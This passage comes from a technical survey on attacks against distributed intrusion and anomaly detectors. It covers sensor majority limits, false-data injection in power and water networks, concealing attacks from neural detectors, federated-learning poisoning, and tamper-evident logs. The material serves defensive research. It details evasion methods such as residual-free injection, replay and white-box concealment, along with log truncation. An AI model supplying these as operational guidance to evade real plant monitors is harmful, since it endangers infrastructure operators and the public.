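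The fusion centre counts how often each sensor disagrees with its decisions, so if lying sensors control those decisions, it isolates the honest ones. A good record can also be misleading. *IPEK* (2026), a trust system for cars that warn each other about road events, considers insiders who report trivial events correctly and lie about important ones. A newly compromised host has a similar advantage, because it earned its record honestly before the takeover. The *IPEK* threat model leaves out attackers that stay silent, which is what a compromised security agent is most likely to do.

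### Trusted sensors and unequal ones

The 50% limit no longer applies if the intruder can't reach a few of the sensors, since the fusion centre can rely on those alone. A majority vote among five such sensors, each wrong 10% of the time, is wrong in 0.9% of cases even if every other sensor in the network sends false reports.

López-Valcarce and Romero's *Defending Surveillance Sensor Networks Against Data-Injection Attacks via Trusted Nodes* studies ways to combine trusted and untrusted sensors, since ignoring the untrusted ones wastes useful information. In its simulations, 400 sensors watch for something spread smoothly over an area, such as a chemical spill. An unprotected detector compares the part of the readings that fits a smooth pattern with the remainder, which it treats as noise. When 22 compromised sensors (5.5% of the network) injected large false readings that didn't fit the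 pattern, the noise looked so large that the detection rate fell towards zero. A poorly protected detector can therefore fail when far fewer than half its sensors are compromised.

They then assumed that 30 or 80 of the sensors were secure. Their most practical detector runs one test for the spill and another for false data, and raises an alarm if either is positive. It worked well against weak and strong attacks but less well against moderate ones, though the difference shrank as more sensors were secured. With no attack, it detected spills slightly less often than the unprotected detector. Another design cancels the expected kind of false data, but in quiet conditions it outperforms the two-test detector only when about a third or more of the sensors are secure. Securing a sensor here includes preventing anyone from altering the conditions around it.

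Differences between sensors can help the intruder. An optimal vote gives a sensor that is right 99% of the time about 11 times the weight of one that is right 60% of the time, so compromising the better sensor gives the intruder as much voting weight as compromising about 11 of the others. A node's position in the network also matters. *Distributed Detection in Tree Topologies with Byzantines* (Kailkhura, Brahma and colleagues, 2013) studies networks in which some nodes pass on the reports of others, and finds that the tolerance limit depends on the share of decisions that the intruder falsifies. If 100 hosts report through ten relays and nothing protects the reports on the way, an intruder can falsify half of them by controlling five relays.

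### Re-checking by peers

Peers can also repeat some of each other's observations. *Lie Rarely, Lie Big* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested this with simulated robots that measure the cells of a grid and share a map. An attacker controls one robot and tries to distort the map while causing few extra alarms. The other robots can re-measure its cells, but each check takes effort away from mapping.

Anand and Pappas derived a lower bound on the chance that a peer checks a given record. The bound rises with the number of neighbours and the number of checks they can make, and falls when those neighbours have many other robots to watch. Robots that followed a fixed script checked 35% of the records, compared with a bound of 19%. Robots run by Qwen3-8B, a small language model, checked 72%, compared with a bound of 41%.

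More checking reduced the damage. In one test, the compromised robot could plan for two extra alarms. It added 278 units of error to the map of the scripted team, which re-checked about 37% of its records, and 99 units to the map of the language-model team, which re-checked 60% to 70%. The attack set off 1.2 extra alarms on individual records with the scripted team and 3.8 with the language-model team.

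The best stealthy attack depends on how often peers check the robot's records. Below a checking rate of about 89%, the compromised robot does the most damage by introducing rare, very large errors into the records that peers are least likely to check. Above that rate, small errors that resemble noise do more damage. If the peers run out of checks early, the robot can freely falsify the remaining records, so Anand and Pappas recommend saving some checks until after the last record is in.

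Re-checking works when the reported condition persists and a peer can observe it. One server can test whether another is accepting connections on an unexpected port, but it can't go back and observe whether a web server read the password file on Tuesday night.

### Recovering the truth about a physical system

Physical systems allow more checks, because physical laws connect one reading to the next. In *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012) found that a monitoring system can work out the true state of such a system despite *s* sensors reporting arbitrary values if and only if the system remains observable no matter which 2*s* sensors are removed. A system is observable if its sensor readings over time leave only one possible state.

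A vehicle that moves at constant speed and carries two position sensors and a speedometer can't tolerate even one lying sensor. If the position sensors disagree by 100 metres, the speedometer can't show which is right, because it doesn't measure where the vehicle is. With three position sensors, the vehicle can tolerate one lying sensor, because readings from any one of the three over time are enough to determine both position and speed.

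The number is 2*s* because an intruder who controls *s* sensors can make two different states look the same. Suppose states A and B produce the same readings on all but 2*s* sensors, and those 2*s* sensors are split into two halves. When the true state is A, an intruder who controls the first half can make it report what it would show in state B. When the true state is B, an intruder who controls the second half can make it report what it would show in state A. The monitoring system receives identical data in both cases.

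The condition is also sufficient. If at most *s* sensors are lying under each of two explanations, then at least the total minus 2*s* sensors are truthful under both. If those sensors determine the state, the two explanations imply the same state.

For almost all systems, the largest number of lying sensors that a group of *p* sensors can tolerate is the largest whole number below *p*/2, so ten sensors can tolerate four. Fawzi and colleagues also showed that engineers can usually bring a system to this maximum by adjusting its control loop. Confirming the number for a particular system is difficult because the obvious method examines up to 2ᵖ combinations of sensors, about a million for 20 sensors and a trillion for 40. Fawzi and colleagues' faster method for recovering the system's state tolerates fewer lying sensors in some systems.

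Detecting false sensor readings requires less redundancy than correcting them. Chen and colleagues describe a detector that recognises attacks on up to *s* sensors if the system remains observable after any *s* sensors are removed, whereas correction requires it to remain observable after any 2*s* are removed. For example, two thermometers in the same room can reveal that one is wrong, but a third is needed to identify which. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends the 2*s* condition to intruders who also control some of the system's actuators, such as valves or motors.

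No physical law links a file read on a host to other measurements, and often, as in *APTInvestBench*, only the host's own records show what happened. When that happens, a group of detectors can't detect false records from that host, let alone correct them.

### When one account controls every host

All these limits concern the number of liars, not how likely an intruder is to reach that number. If 100 hosts each have an independent 10% chance of compromise, the probability that at least half are compromised is about 6 in 10²⁴.

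Intruders rarely compromise computers independently, though. If all 100 hosts accept the same administrator account and an intruder has a 10% chance of stealing it, the average number of compromised hosts is still ten, but the chance that the intruder controls a majority is now 10%. Adding a thousand more hosts under the same account doesn't reduce that chance. A shared software flaw or a central service that configures every agent has the same effect. The cryptocurrency-mining campaign described earlier would have been very unlikely to reach its scale if its servers had been compromised independently.

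Honest sensors also tend to fail together. Hosts that run the same model trained on the same data are likely to miss the same disguised attack, so their votes provide much less evidence than the same number of independent votes would.

Fawzi and colleagues assume that the set of compromised sensors stays the same while the monitoring system estimates the state, arguing that taking over a sensor is slow compared with the estimation. This is reasonable for a controller that updates many times a second, but it poorly describes a detector that gathers evidence over days, during which an intruder can take over more hosts.

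A more realistic calculation counts separately controlled groups instead of machines. A company might have 500 servers under one administrator account, a firewall under another, and activity logs that its cloud provider keeps. For this purpose, it has three sensors. If an intruder steals the server account, the firewall and the provider's logs can still outvote the 500 servers on anything that both of them can see. That excludes most of what happens inside a server.

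### Detectors that share alerts or models

Collaborative intrusion detection, in which several detectors exchange findings, has the same problem. *A Collaborative Intrusion Detection System Using Snort IDS Nodes* (2025) notes that such a system is viable only if its nodes can trust each other, and that a central node gives attackers a single target.

Most recent research on groups with malicious members concerns federated learning. Each member trains a model on its own records and sends only the model to a server, which combines the members' models into a shared one. Organisations can therefore learn from each other without sharing their logs. However, Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026) observe in *BRFID* that the members of a network that needs intrusion detection include compromised hosts, so it is wrong to assume that all members are honest.

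Muallem and colleagues simulated three members that trained on a public set of network traffic. One was malicious and reversed the "attack" and "harmless" labels on part of its training data. Each member contributed 100 decision trees, and the shared detector took a majority vote of all 300.

| Share of labels reversed | Accuracy of the shared detector | Accuracy of the malicious member's own model |
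|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.94% | 99.82% |
| 40% | 99.94% | 97.65% |
| 60% | 99.96% | 84.33% |

The shared detector hardly changed because 200 honest trees outvoted 100 poisoned ones. If two of the three members had been malicious, their trees would have held the majority. The result comes from a single simulation and depends on the voting. Muallem and colleagues expect poisoning to do more damage if the server averages the members' model parameters, but they have not yet tested this. They also note that the server could identify the malicious member by testing each model on a common data set, since the malicious member's model became much less accurate once that member had reversed at least 40% of its labels.

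Sameera K. M., Vinod P. and colleagues built the defence *WeiDetect* (2025) on this idea. The server scores every member's model on its own validation data, fits a statistical distribution to the scores, and discards the outliers. Compared with other defences on two public data sets, this raised the shared detector's F1 score by 1% to 14% and the share of targeted attacks it found by up to 70%.

These gains require that at most a third of the members are malicious, that the server is honest, and that the intruder can change a member's training data but not its training process or the finished model. An intruder with full control of a host could change those too. Sameera K. M. and colleagues also cite an attack in which compromised household and office devices planted a hidden weakness in the shared detector and got past advanced defences. Such a weakness affects only traffic the attacker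 chooses, so the model can still score well on ordinary validation data.

*FedGreed* (2025), a method for federated learning in general, claims that training will succeed even if malicious members equal or outnumber honest ones. This is consistent with the 50% limit because the method selects models by their prediction error, which the server can measure reliably only on data it trusts. The trusted data play the same role as the secure sensors in the chemical-spill example.

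None of these defences corrects the records that a compromised host feeds to the finished detector, however many honest members helped to train it.

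## Can an attacker who controls some sensors fool a model of the whole system?

In a water network or a factory, physical laws connect the readings. If water leaves a tank, the level has to fall, so an attacker who falsifies one reading may contradict several others.

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) describes how the Stuxnet worm slowed Iran's uranium centrifuges and altered the relevant readings sent to the monitoring system, so the sabotage did not appear as an anomaly.

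In a typical plant, small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers read the sensors and operate the pumps and valves. They report to a central monitoring system, which feeds the detector. Some of these devices are decades old and support neither authentication nor encryption, so an attacker on the plant's network can alter readings in transit. An attacker who takes over one controller also controls the sensors connected to it, which may be a small part of the plant. Researchers have studied how much such an attacker can hide, first with equations and later with learned detectors.

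### A false change that leaves no residual

Suppose two pipes join into one, and each of the three has a flow sensor. The incoming pipes carry 10 and 5 litres per second, so the sensors read 10, 5 and 15. Engineers write this as *z* = *Hx*, where *x* lists the unknown quantities (the two incoming flows), *z* lists the readings, and the matrix *H* describes how each reading depends on *x*. The rows of *H* are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1).

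The monitoring system finds the flows that best fit the readings and uses them as its prediction to calculate the residual.

| | Readings | Best-fitting flows | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 10, 5, 15 | 10, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the first reading | 13, 5, 15 | 12, 4 | 1, 1, −1 |
| Attacker adds 3 to the first and third readings | 13, 5, 18 | 13, 5 | 0, 0, 0 |

The change in the last row is (3, 0, 3), which equals *Hc* for *c* = (3, 0). Adding any *Hc* to the readings does not change the residual, because *Hx* + *Hc* = *H*(*x* + *c*), the readings of a plant whose true state is *x* + *c*. This remains true when the readings contain noise. The attacker must know *H* and control every sensor that the change affects, but does not need to know the true flows. In this example, controlling any two of the three sensors is enough, while a false reading from only one always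 leaves a residual.

Liu, Ning and Reiter described this attack, called false-data injection, for electric power grids in 2009. Grids have many more sensors than the three pipes, but an attacker may need to control only a few. Four false measurements can be enough in a standard test grid with 14 connection points, according to *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2011).

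### Attacks on a system that changes over time

The pipe monitor checks each set of readings separately. A monitor that also models how the system changes over time is harder to fool. Suppose a car has one position sensor and one speedometer. Any position can go with any speed, so a single pair of readings can't reveal an attack. Over time, though, the position has to change at the rate the speedometer shows. If an attacker makes the reported position drift by an extra two metres per second, the readings contradict each other unless the attacker also adds two metres per second to the reported speed.

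*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) identifies exactly which attacks a monitor of this kind cannot detect. An attack is undetectable if the readings it produces always match those of an unattacked system that started from some other state. Suppose the attacker has added 100 metres to the car's reported position since before monitoring began. The readings then match those of an unattacked car that started 100 metres further ahead, so no calculation from them can expose the attack. If the attacker starts adding the 100 metres later, the sudden jump in position reveals the attack.

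A system's zero dynamics are the combinations of movements and inputs that leave every sensor reading at zero. An attacker can add such a combination to the system's normal behaviour without changing what the monitor receives. If the components the attacker controls allow no such combination, the monitor can detect any attack on them.

A dynamic monitor can detect much more than a static check. In the 14-point grid, Pasqualetti and colleagues showed that a dynamic monitor always detects false measurement data if it has an exact measurement of the electrical angle at one connection point or generator. The static check missed attacks on four measurements. A static check also cannot detect any attack on the physical process, such as opening a valve, because uncompromised sensors then report a physically possible state.

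These results assume a linear system, a monitor that knows it exactly, and no noise. Noise helps the attacker, who can hide a slow drift inside the sensors' normal error. Control over equipment helps even more. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker who knows the system and can alter both the commands and the readings is provably undetectable. Such an attacker changes the process and subtracts the effect of the change from the readings. Pasqualetti and colleagues gave an example, using a model of a municipal water network, in which an attacker steals water from a reservoir and the monitor cannot detect it.

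### Hiding an attack from a neural network

Engineers often lack exact equations for a plant, so researchers train neural networks on its normal readings. Erba and colleagues tested how well these networks resist an attacker who controls only some of the readings. Their main target was an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings and reproduces unusual ones poorly. The detector raises an alarm if the mean squared error across all sensors stays above the 99.5th percentile of errors on the training data.

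Erba and colleagues used two water-distribution data sets. BATADAL comes from a simulated network with 43 readings, and its training data cover a year of normal operation. WADI comes from a physical test network in Singapore. They used 82 of its sensors, with 14 days of normal operation and two further days that included 15 attacks on the physical process. Before any concealment, the detector's recall (the share of attacked moments it flagged) was 0.60 in BATADAL and 0.68 in WADI, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in both.

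They compared three ways of hiding these attacks. In a replay attack, the attacker substitutes readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. A white-box attacker knows the detector and its threshold, and adjusts the controlled readings until the error falls. A black-box attacker knows only that some neural network is in use, so they collect normal readings, train a separate autoencoder on them, and use it to make abnormal readings look normal.

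The table shows the detector's recall on WADI, where it was 0.68 without concealment.

| Readings the attacker controls | Replay | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 82 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 70 | 0.55 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 30 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Those of one controller | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

Replaying old sensor readings hides an attack well when the attacker replaces every current reading. When the attacker replaces only some, yesterday's pump readings may appear beside today's tank levels, and the mismatch can be easier to detect than the attack itself. On the BATADAL dataset, replaying 25 of the 43 readings raised the detector's recall from 0.60 to 0.94. Erba and colleagues concluded that replay fails to conceal anomalies when the attacker controls fewer than 95% of the readings. On the WADI dataset, however, replaying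 four well-chosen readings did lower the recall, though replay came close to its full effect only when the attacker controlled nearly all the readings.

The white-box attacker needed only four of the 82 sensors to cut the detector's recall to 0.12. Erba and colleagues chose the four that had mattered most in an unrestricted attack, so this is a best case for the attacker. However, an attacker who took over a single controller, and could not freely choose the sensors, also cut recall to 0.12. The attack was less effective on BATADAL, where recall was 0.35 when the attacker controlled four of 43 readings.

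Erba and colleagues also ran the detector live on the Singapore network and simulated an attacker who could alter every reading. The detector caught four of five manipulations when they were not concealed, and none when the attacker concealed them with either the white-box or the black-box method. The black-box method took about five milliseconds to produce each set of readings, while the sensors reported every ten seconds.

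Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems*, looked for the smallest number of sensors an attacker must falsify to hide an attack for its whole duration. Their detector forecasts a water treatment plant's next readings and compares them with the actual readings. An attacker who knows the model can send it the forecast values as sensor readings, so that those sensors show no error. A search then adjusts the false values to reduce the errors on sensors the attacker doesn't control. On average, hiding an attack took 2.87 of 12 sensors. When the detector also monitored on-off equipment such as pumps, it took 3.74 of 26 sensors and devices.

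These numbers are well below the half that an attacker must control to blind a group of similar, independent detectors that vote. Sensors in a plant measure different things, so there may be only a few others that can contradict a particular false reading.

In both studies, the false readings go to the detector while the plant's controllers act on true ones, which gives the attacker an important advantage. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) considers an attacker whose false readings reach both, so each reading has to look normal to the detector and also make the controller do what the attacker wants. Zizzo and colleagues note that one study with this restriction found no effective attack, even though its attacker had perfect knowledge of the detector and the plant's future behaviour. A plant can impose the restriction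 by feeding the detector the same data that the controllers use, but this fails if the attacker takes over a controller and makes it report different data, as in Stuxnet.

Results from water networks may not carry over to other plants. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, tested 11 detectors on records from a sodium test loop with 143 channels and on a simulated chemical plant. He fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, or about three alarms a day. In both plants, even the best detector of each type flagged practically none of the replayed readings, probably because the processes ran at a steady state, so old readings looked much like current ones. He also found that detectors can perform better in simulation than on real equipment. The best statistical detector caught an artificial oscillation in the flow 100% of the time in the simulator but 6%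 of the time in the real loop.

### Measuring what a detector cannot see

An attacker may want to create a false impression rather than hide a real attack, for example by making a worn pump look healthy so that nobody repairs it. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to find the groups of sensors that would let an attacker do this. Its score, the visibility margin, is the least evidence the attacker must show the detector per unit of harm to a particular decision.

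Suppose an attacker can make two kinds of change to the readings. The detector responds with strength 1 to each unit of the first kind and 0.1 to each unit of the second, and a unit of either kind does one unit of harm if it affects the decision. The margin is the smallest detector response the attacker can cause per unit of harm. If only the first kind affects the decision, the margin is 1. If only the second does, the margin is 0.1, so the attacker can do ten times as much harm for the same response. If both affect it equally, the attacker can put 99% of the change into the second kind, and the margin is just below 0.1.

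The general formula is Γ² = 1/(*u*ᵀ*A*⁺*u*), where *u* lists how much harm each kind of change does and *A* records how strongly the detector responds to each combination of changes. *A*⁺ is the inverse of *A*, or its pseudoinverse if *A* has no inverse. In the example with both kinds of change, Γ² = 1/(1/1 + 1/0.01) = 1/101. If some harmful change produces no response, the margin is zero, as with the *Hc* changes in the pipe example.

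The formula assumes that the detector responds in proportion to small changes, which is only approximately true of a neural network. If a group of sensors is "blind to first order", an attacker who controls them can therefore make a harmful change that the detector misses when it is small but may notice when it is larger. The calculation takes about 85 microseconds, roughly a seventieth of the time needed to search for one actual attack.

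Chebolu and colleagues tested it on a hydraulic test rig with 17 channels. Four models used the data to assess the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator (a vessel that stores fluid under pressure). The main detector uses principal component analysis to find combinations of readings that barely vary in normal operation. In the pipe example, one such combination is the first reading plus the second minus the third. The detector monitors eight of these combinations and raises an alarm when they move too far from their usual values.

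The detector did well on the usual tests, flagging 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel and raising false alarms 3.18% of the time. But when Chebolu and colleagues checked groups of one to four channels against each of the four decisions, it was blind to first order in 64.7% of the pairs of group and decision. Random corruption rarely points in a blind direction, but an attacker can choose one. The number of feature combinations the detector watches also matters. An attacker can scale and shift each controlled channel, so four channels allow eight kinds of change. With four combinations or fewer, at least 98.9% of the pairs were blind, while a detector that used all 85 features had no blind pairs.

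An attacker who controls the same sensors can pose a serious risk to one decision and almost none to another. For one pair, a temperature sensor and a vibration sensor, the margin was about 450 times smaller for the accumulator than for the cooler. An attack within the same limits shifted the accumulator's score by 0.13 and the cooler's by 0.0008. A score that ignores the decision would be the same in both cases.

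In tests of actual attacks on one or two channels, those that sought to cause harm and ignored the detector set off an alarm at least 94.8% of the time. Attacks that followed the visibility margin caused a falsely reassuring verdict in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, including cases that also raised an alarm, compared with 5.1% to 7.3% for attacks that only tried to stay hidden. But the margin-guided attacks still triggered alarms about half the time, so a low margin does not guarantee success.

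A learned detector can respond to every harmful change and still respond too weakly to raise an alarm. Chebolu and colleagues tested GDN, which uses a graph neural network to learn how sensors relate to each other, and TranAD, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Every harmful change they examined produced some response to first order, but the margins ranged from 0.0029 to 1,138 for GDN and from 0.010 to 3,112 for TranAD. In each of four training runs, margin-guided attacks found 24 to 34 vulnerable combinations of sensors and decision for GDN and 24 to 39 for TranAD. In the one run with a reported comparison, attacks that only tried to stay hidden found 12 for GDN and 19 for TranAD.

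The attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the models. On the hydraulic rig, attacks designed on imitation models with the same architecture caused between about 37% and 100% as much harm as attacks designed on the real ones.

A company could use the margin to decide which sensors to inspect first. In a test with 94 successful attacks among 680 cases, inspecting the ten lowest-margin cases found a median of four attacks, compared with none for a random order. A simpler score, which measures only how much the readings affect the decision, also found four. After 100 inspections, the simpler score had found 16 and the margin 15. The margin's main advantage is therefore that it identifies the change the detector misses.

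The margin poorly predicts how much damage an attack will do. Its correlation with harm was −0.075 across all operating conditions and attacks on the rig. The tests covered one laboratory rig and one set of agricultural data, and the attackers kept control of the same sensors throughout. Chebolu and colleagues did not test the detectors together with physical laws that would rule out some false readings.

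### Protecting the right sensors

If a plant can secure only a few sensors, which ones it secures matters more than how many. In the pipe example, securing one sensor leaves the attacker two, enough to deceive the monitor about the individual flows. To rule out every undetected change, the plant has to secure two sensors, as many as there are unknown flows. But if the plant's decisions depend only on the total, securing the third sensor is enough. The attacker can still add 3 to one incoming flow reading and subtract 3 from the other, but the total stays correct.

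Chebolu and colleagues proved that adding an independent check can never lower the visibility margin. In the two-change example, suppose a new sensor responds with strength 0.5 to the change that is barely detectable. The margin for that change rises from 0.1 to √(0.01 + 0.25), or about 0.51. They found a similar effect in the agricultural data, where a model predicts crop yields from five sources. Six of the 31 possible groups of sources allowed a harmful change that was undetectable. A direct check on fertiliser use reduced the number of such groups to two, and adding a check on the area planted reduced it to zero.

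A physical law can sometimes provide the check without new hardware. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues applied a street-junction check to pedestrian counts, and it worked although only 1.18% of the walkable segments had counters. The check reduced undetected distortion by as much as 54%, but by 9% when they replaced the street map with a network based only on distances between places. Most of the benefit therefore came from the law, not from comparing nearby counters.

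Adding a different kind of detector can also catch some attacks that the first one misses. One of Blakely's detectors looks for sudden changes in the readings, so it misses a constant shift. It also ranked sensors frozen at a false value as less suspicious than healthy ones. A detector that compares levels caught the frozen sensors almost perfectly. But no combination of detectors can catch false readings that match a possible state of the plant in every respect.

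Securing a sensor usually means having it sign its readings, so that nobody can alter them on the way. Signatures don't protect against an authorised insider, or an attacker who controls the signing device or changes the physical conditions around the sensor. Erba and colleagues note that authenticating every signal would burden normal operation, and that an attacker could still alter the readings on the computer that runs the detector. Anand and colleagues warn that encryption can add delays that make a control system unstable.

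### Limiting undetected damage

Plants can also accept that some attacks will go unnoticed and limit the damage those attacks do. Chebolu and colleagues credit Urbina and colleagues (2016) with showing that hidden attackers could cause substantial damage despite widely used industrial detectors. Urbina and colleagues proposed judging detectors by the harm an undetected attacker can do at a fixed rate of false alarms. This measure is more informative than the share of known attacks a detector catches, because a patient attacker will stay below the detector's threshold.

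Suppose a monitor predicts a tank's level each minute from the last reported level and the known flows, and raises an alarm when the report differs from the prediction by more than 1 centimetre. An attacker can add 0.9 centimetres to the error every minute without raising an alarm, so after an hour the reported level is 54 centimetres above the true one. Now suppose the monitor uses a cumulative test, which adds up the differences, subtracts an allowance of 0.2 centimetres a minute, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches 3. An attacker who avoids an alarm can then raise the reported level by less than 15 centimetres in an hour (60 × 0.2 + 3). Lowering the allowance or the threshold reduces this error further but produces more false alarms.

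The controller also affects how much harm a hidden attack can do. Huisman, Lefeber and colleagues (2025), in *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems*, redesign it so that the plant behaves as before in normal operation but responds differently to false readings. They choose the version of the controller that minimizes the set of states into which a hidden attacker could push the plant. Because the method doesn't depend on raising an alarm, it helps even if the attacker knows the detector perfectly. It requires that the attacker cannot alter the commands sent to the equipment, and that the sensors outside the attacker's control still reveal any instability. They tested it in a simulation of four connected tanks.

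### Probing the plant

If a monitor only receives data, an attacker has time to prepare convincing false readings. An active monitor makes small, secret changes to the plant's commands and checks whether the sensors respond. Suppose a controller opens or closes a valve slightly at random each minute, which raises or lowers the flow by 0.1 litres per second. The flow sensor's usual noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the effect is not visible in a single reading. But the controller knows the sequence, so it can average how far the readings moved in the expected direction. This average should be close to 0.1 if the readings are true and close to zero if they are replayed. The gap between these values is about two standard deviations of the average after 100 minutes, and more than six after 1,000 minutes.

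This exposes an attacker who replaces the live readings with a recording, even one who replays every sensor. It can also expose an attacker who generates false readings from a model of the plant, because that model doesn't include the secret changes.

Probing does not help against an attacker who alters the live readings instead of replacing them. In the pipe example, the attacker adds 3 to the first and third readings as they arrive. If a secret change raises the true flow from 10 to 10.1, the false reading rises from 13 to 13.1, which is the change the monitor checks for. Pasqualetti and colleagues proved this for linear systems in general. The effects of the attack and the probe add up, so an attack that is undetectable without a probe remains undetectable with one, even if the attacker doesn't know the secret signal. They concluded that, in the worst case, an active monitor can detect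 no more than a passive one that is given the system's dynamics.

An attacker who learns the secret signal can also include its effect in simulated readings. The signal must therefore come from somewhere the attacker does not control, and the attacker must not be able to read the commands. Stronger probes work faster but disturb the process more. Some sensors cannot be probed at all; for example, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues point out that a city can't make pedestrians walk past its counters.

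Probing becomes more powerful when combined with a few secure sensors. *Zonotope-Based Active Exposure of Stealthy Deception Attacks in Sensor-Fusion Systems* (Tian, Li and Zhong, 2026) studies vehicles that combine several sensors, more than one of which an attacker may control. The method uses the secure sensors to calculate which readings the suspicious ones could give if they were not compromised. It then picks the small steering changes that move those readings as far as possible from the ones the attacker would fabricate. The attacker in this model knows the vehicle, its controller and the alarm threshold, but fabricates readings without accounting for the extra steering. In a simulated drone, the method exposed hidden attacks on satellite navigation and lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. Because it considers every combination of compromised sensors, the computation doubles with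 each additional suspicious sensor.

A company could test a computer in a similar way, by running a harmless program that the detector should report. If the agent has stopped, or an intruder is replaying old records, the report will not arrive. But an intruder who removes only the records of their own activity would let the test event through, and the machine would pass the test.

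## Can a machine's records be protected from the machine itself?

An intruder who takes over a host can filter the records it sends from then on and delete the older ones that show how they got in. *CUSTOS* (Paccagnella, Datta and colleagues, 2020), which describes a different system from the 2026 one of the same name, cites a 2018 survey by the security company Carbon Black in which 72% of incident responders had come across tampered logs. Some attack tools gain administrator rights and wipe the logs with a single command.

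Signing a machine's records with an ordinary key doesn't protect them from an intruder who controls the machine. The machine needs the key to sign its next record, so the intruder can find the key in memory and use it to sign a rewritten history. In the late 1990s, cryptographers got around this by having the machine destroy each key immediately after using it.

### Keys that no longer exist

Bellare and Yee defined the goal of forward integrity in 1997. An intruder who takes over a logging machine must not be able to change records the machine has already protected without someone noticing. Schneier and Kelsey published a design for secure logs on untrusted machines the following year.

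In a simple version, the machine starts with a secret key *K*₁, and a separate trusted computer, the verifier, keeps a copy. For each record, the machine computes a tag, a short code that depends on the record and the current key, and stores it beside the record. It then hashes the key to get the next one, starting with *K*₂ = *H*(*K*₁), and erases the old key. A hash function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so anyone who has *K*₂ can compute every later key but not *K*₁.

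Suppose the intruder in the web server example takes over just before the machine writes record 1,000. Record 640 shows the web server starting an unfamiliar program, and record 990 shows it reading the password file. The intruder finds *K*₁₀₀₀ in memory, but to alter record 640 they need a tag made with *K*₆₄₀, which is no longer on the machine. If tags are 64 bits long, a guess succeeds about once in 18 billion billion tries. The verifier hashes *K*₁ 639 times to get *K*₆₄₀, recomputes the tag and finds that it doesn't match. Deleting record 640 and moving the later records up also fails, because the verifier checks the old record 641 against the wrong key.

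The intruder has the keys for record 1,000 and every record after it. They can omit or invent events, and each false record will carry a correct tag.

The scheme assumes that the machine really erases its keys. *Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, explains that copies can survive if the operating system writes memory to disk or a compiler removes an erasure step that looks unnecessary. Their system, WinSeal, prevents both, but they accept two small remaining risks, one of which is that Linux may move a block of memory without clearing the old copy. The verifier's copy of *K*₁ must also stay secret, because anyone who steals it can rewrite the whole log. WinSeal limits the damage by starting from a new random key every 65,536 records.

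### Cutting off the end of the log

Even with key erasure, the intruder can delete records 640 to 999 and add nothing. The remaining 639 records all have correct tags, and the log looks as if the machine stopped there. The verifier needs separate evidence of how long the log should be.

One solution is a running tag. The machine combines each new tag with the total so far using XOR, which compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ, and keeps only the new total. If the first three tags are 0110, 1011 and 0101, the totals are 0110, 1101 and 1000. An intruder who arrives after the third record finds only 1000. To delete that record unnoticed, they need the previous total, 1101. They can't work it out without the third tag, which they can't recompute because its key is gone.

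If a log is checked against a single total, one wrong record makes the whole check fail without showing which record is wrong. Saving the total from time to time would locate the damage, but *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) shows that an intruder can then cut the log off at any saved total and present that total as the latest one. KennyLoggings, an earlier system, has this weakness because it stores its tags unencrypted.

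Their own system, Nitro, encrypts each saved total with a one-time secret and then erases the secret. If it saves a total every 100 records and the intruder alters record 640, the verifier finds that the totals match up to record 600, so those 600 records are still usable. Zhao and colleagues replayed two recorded attacks 20 times each, saving a total after every record. Nitro detected every alteration and correctly recovered the unaltered part of the log.

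An intruder can still delete the whole log along with the current total. The verifier will notice, but won't learn what happened. An ordinary crash can have the same effect if it destroys a total that existed only in memory. *HARDLOG* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) points out that systems that detect tampering this way tend to raise false alarms after crashes.

### The gap before protection begins

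A record is safe only once it has a cryptographic tag or has left the machine. Conventional audit software puts each record in a queue in the kernel's memory, and another program collects it later. Many secure logs added their protection at that later stage, assuming that each event was protected as soon as it happened. Paccagnella, Liao and colleagues showed in 2020 that an intruder who gains control while the records of the break-in are still in the queue can change or remove them before they are protected. The machine then protects a false record, which passes every later check.

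Mishra and Sekar measured how long records remain exposed. With Linux Audit's standard software on a busy machine, records remained exposed for one to ten seconds. The faster eAudit usually took about 75 milliseconds on a busy machine but about seven seconds on an idle one, and occasionally close to 100 seconds. Each processor core in eAudit keeps its own batch of records and sends it only when the core handles another event, so a batch on an idle core can wait a long time.

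Mishra and Sekar then timed 15 recent, publicly available exploits that turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. The three fastest took 8, 10 and 15 milliseconds from launch to shutting down the logger. Ahmad and colleagues, by contrast, found that the attacks they examined could easily take hundreds of milliseconds. The findings are compatible because Mishra and Sekar deliberately picked the fastest exploits. But a defender can't choose which exploit an intruder uses, so it is safer to aim to protect records within a few milliseconds.

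Designers can close the gap between a record's creation and its protection by having the kernel tag each record as soon as it exists, or shorten the gap by moving records off the machine faster. Tagging makes tampering detectable but does not stop an intruder from destroying the evidence.

### Sending records to another machine

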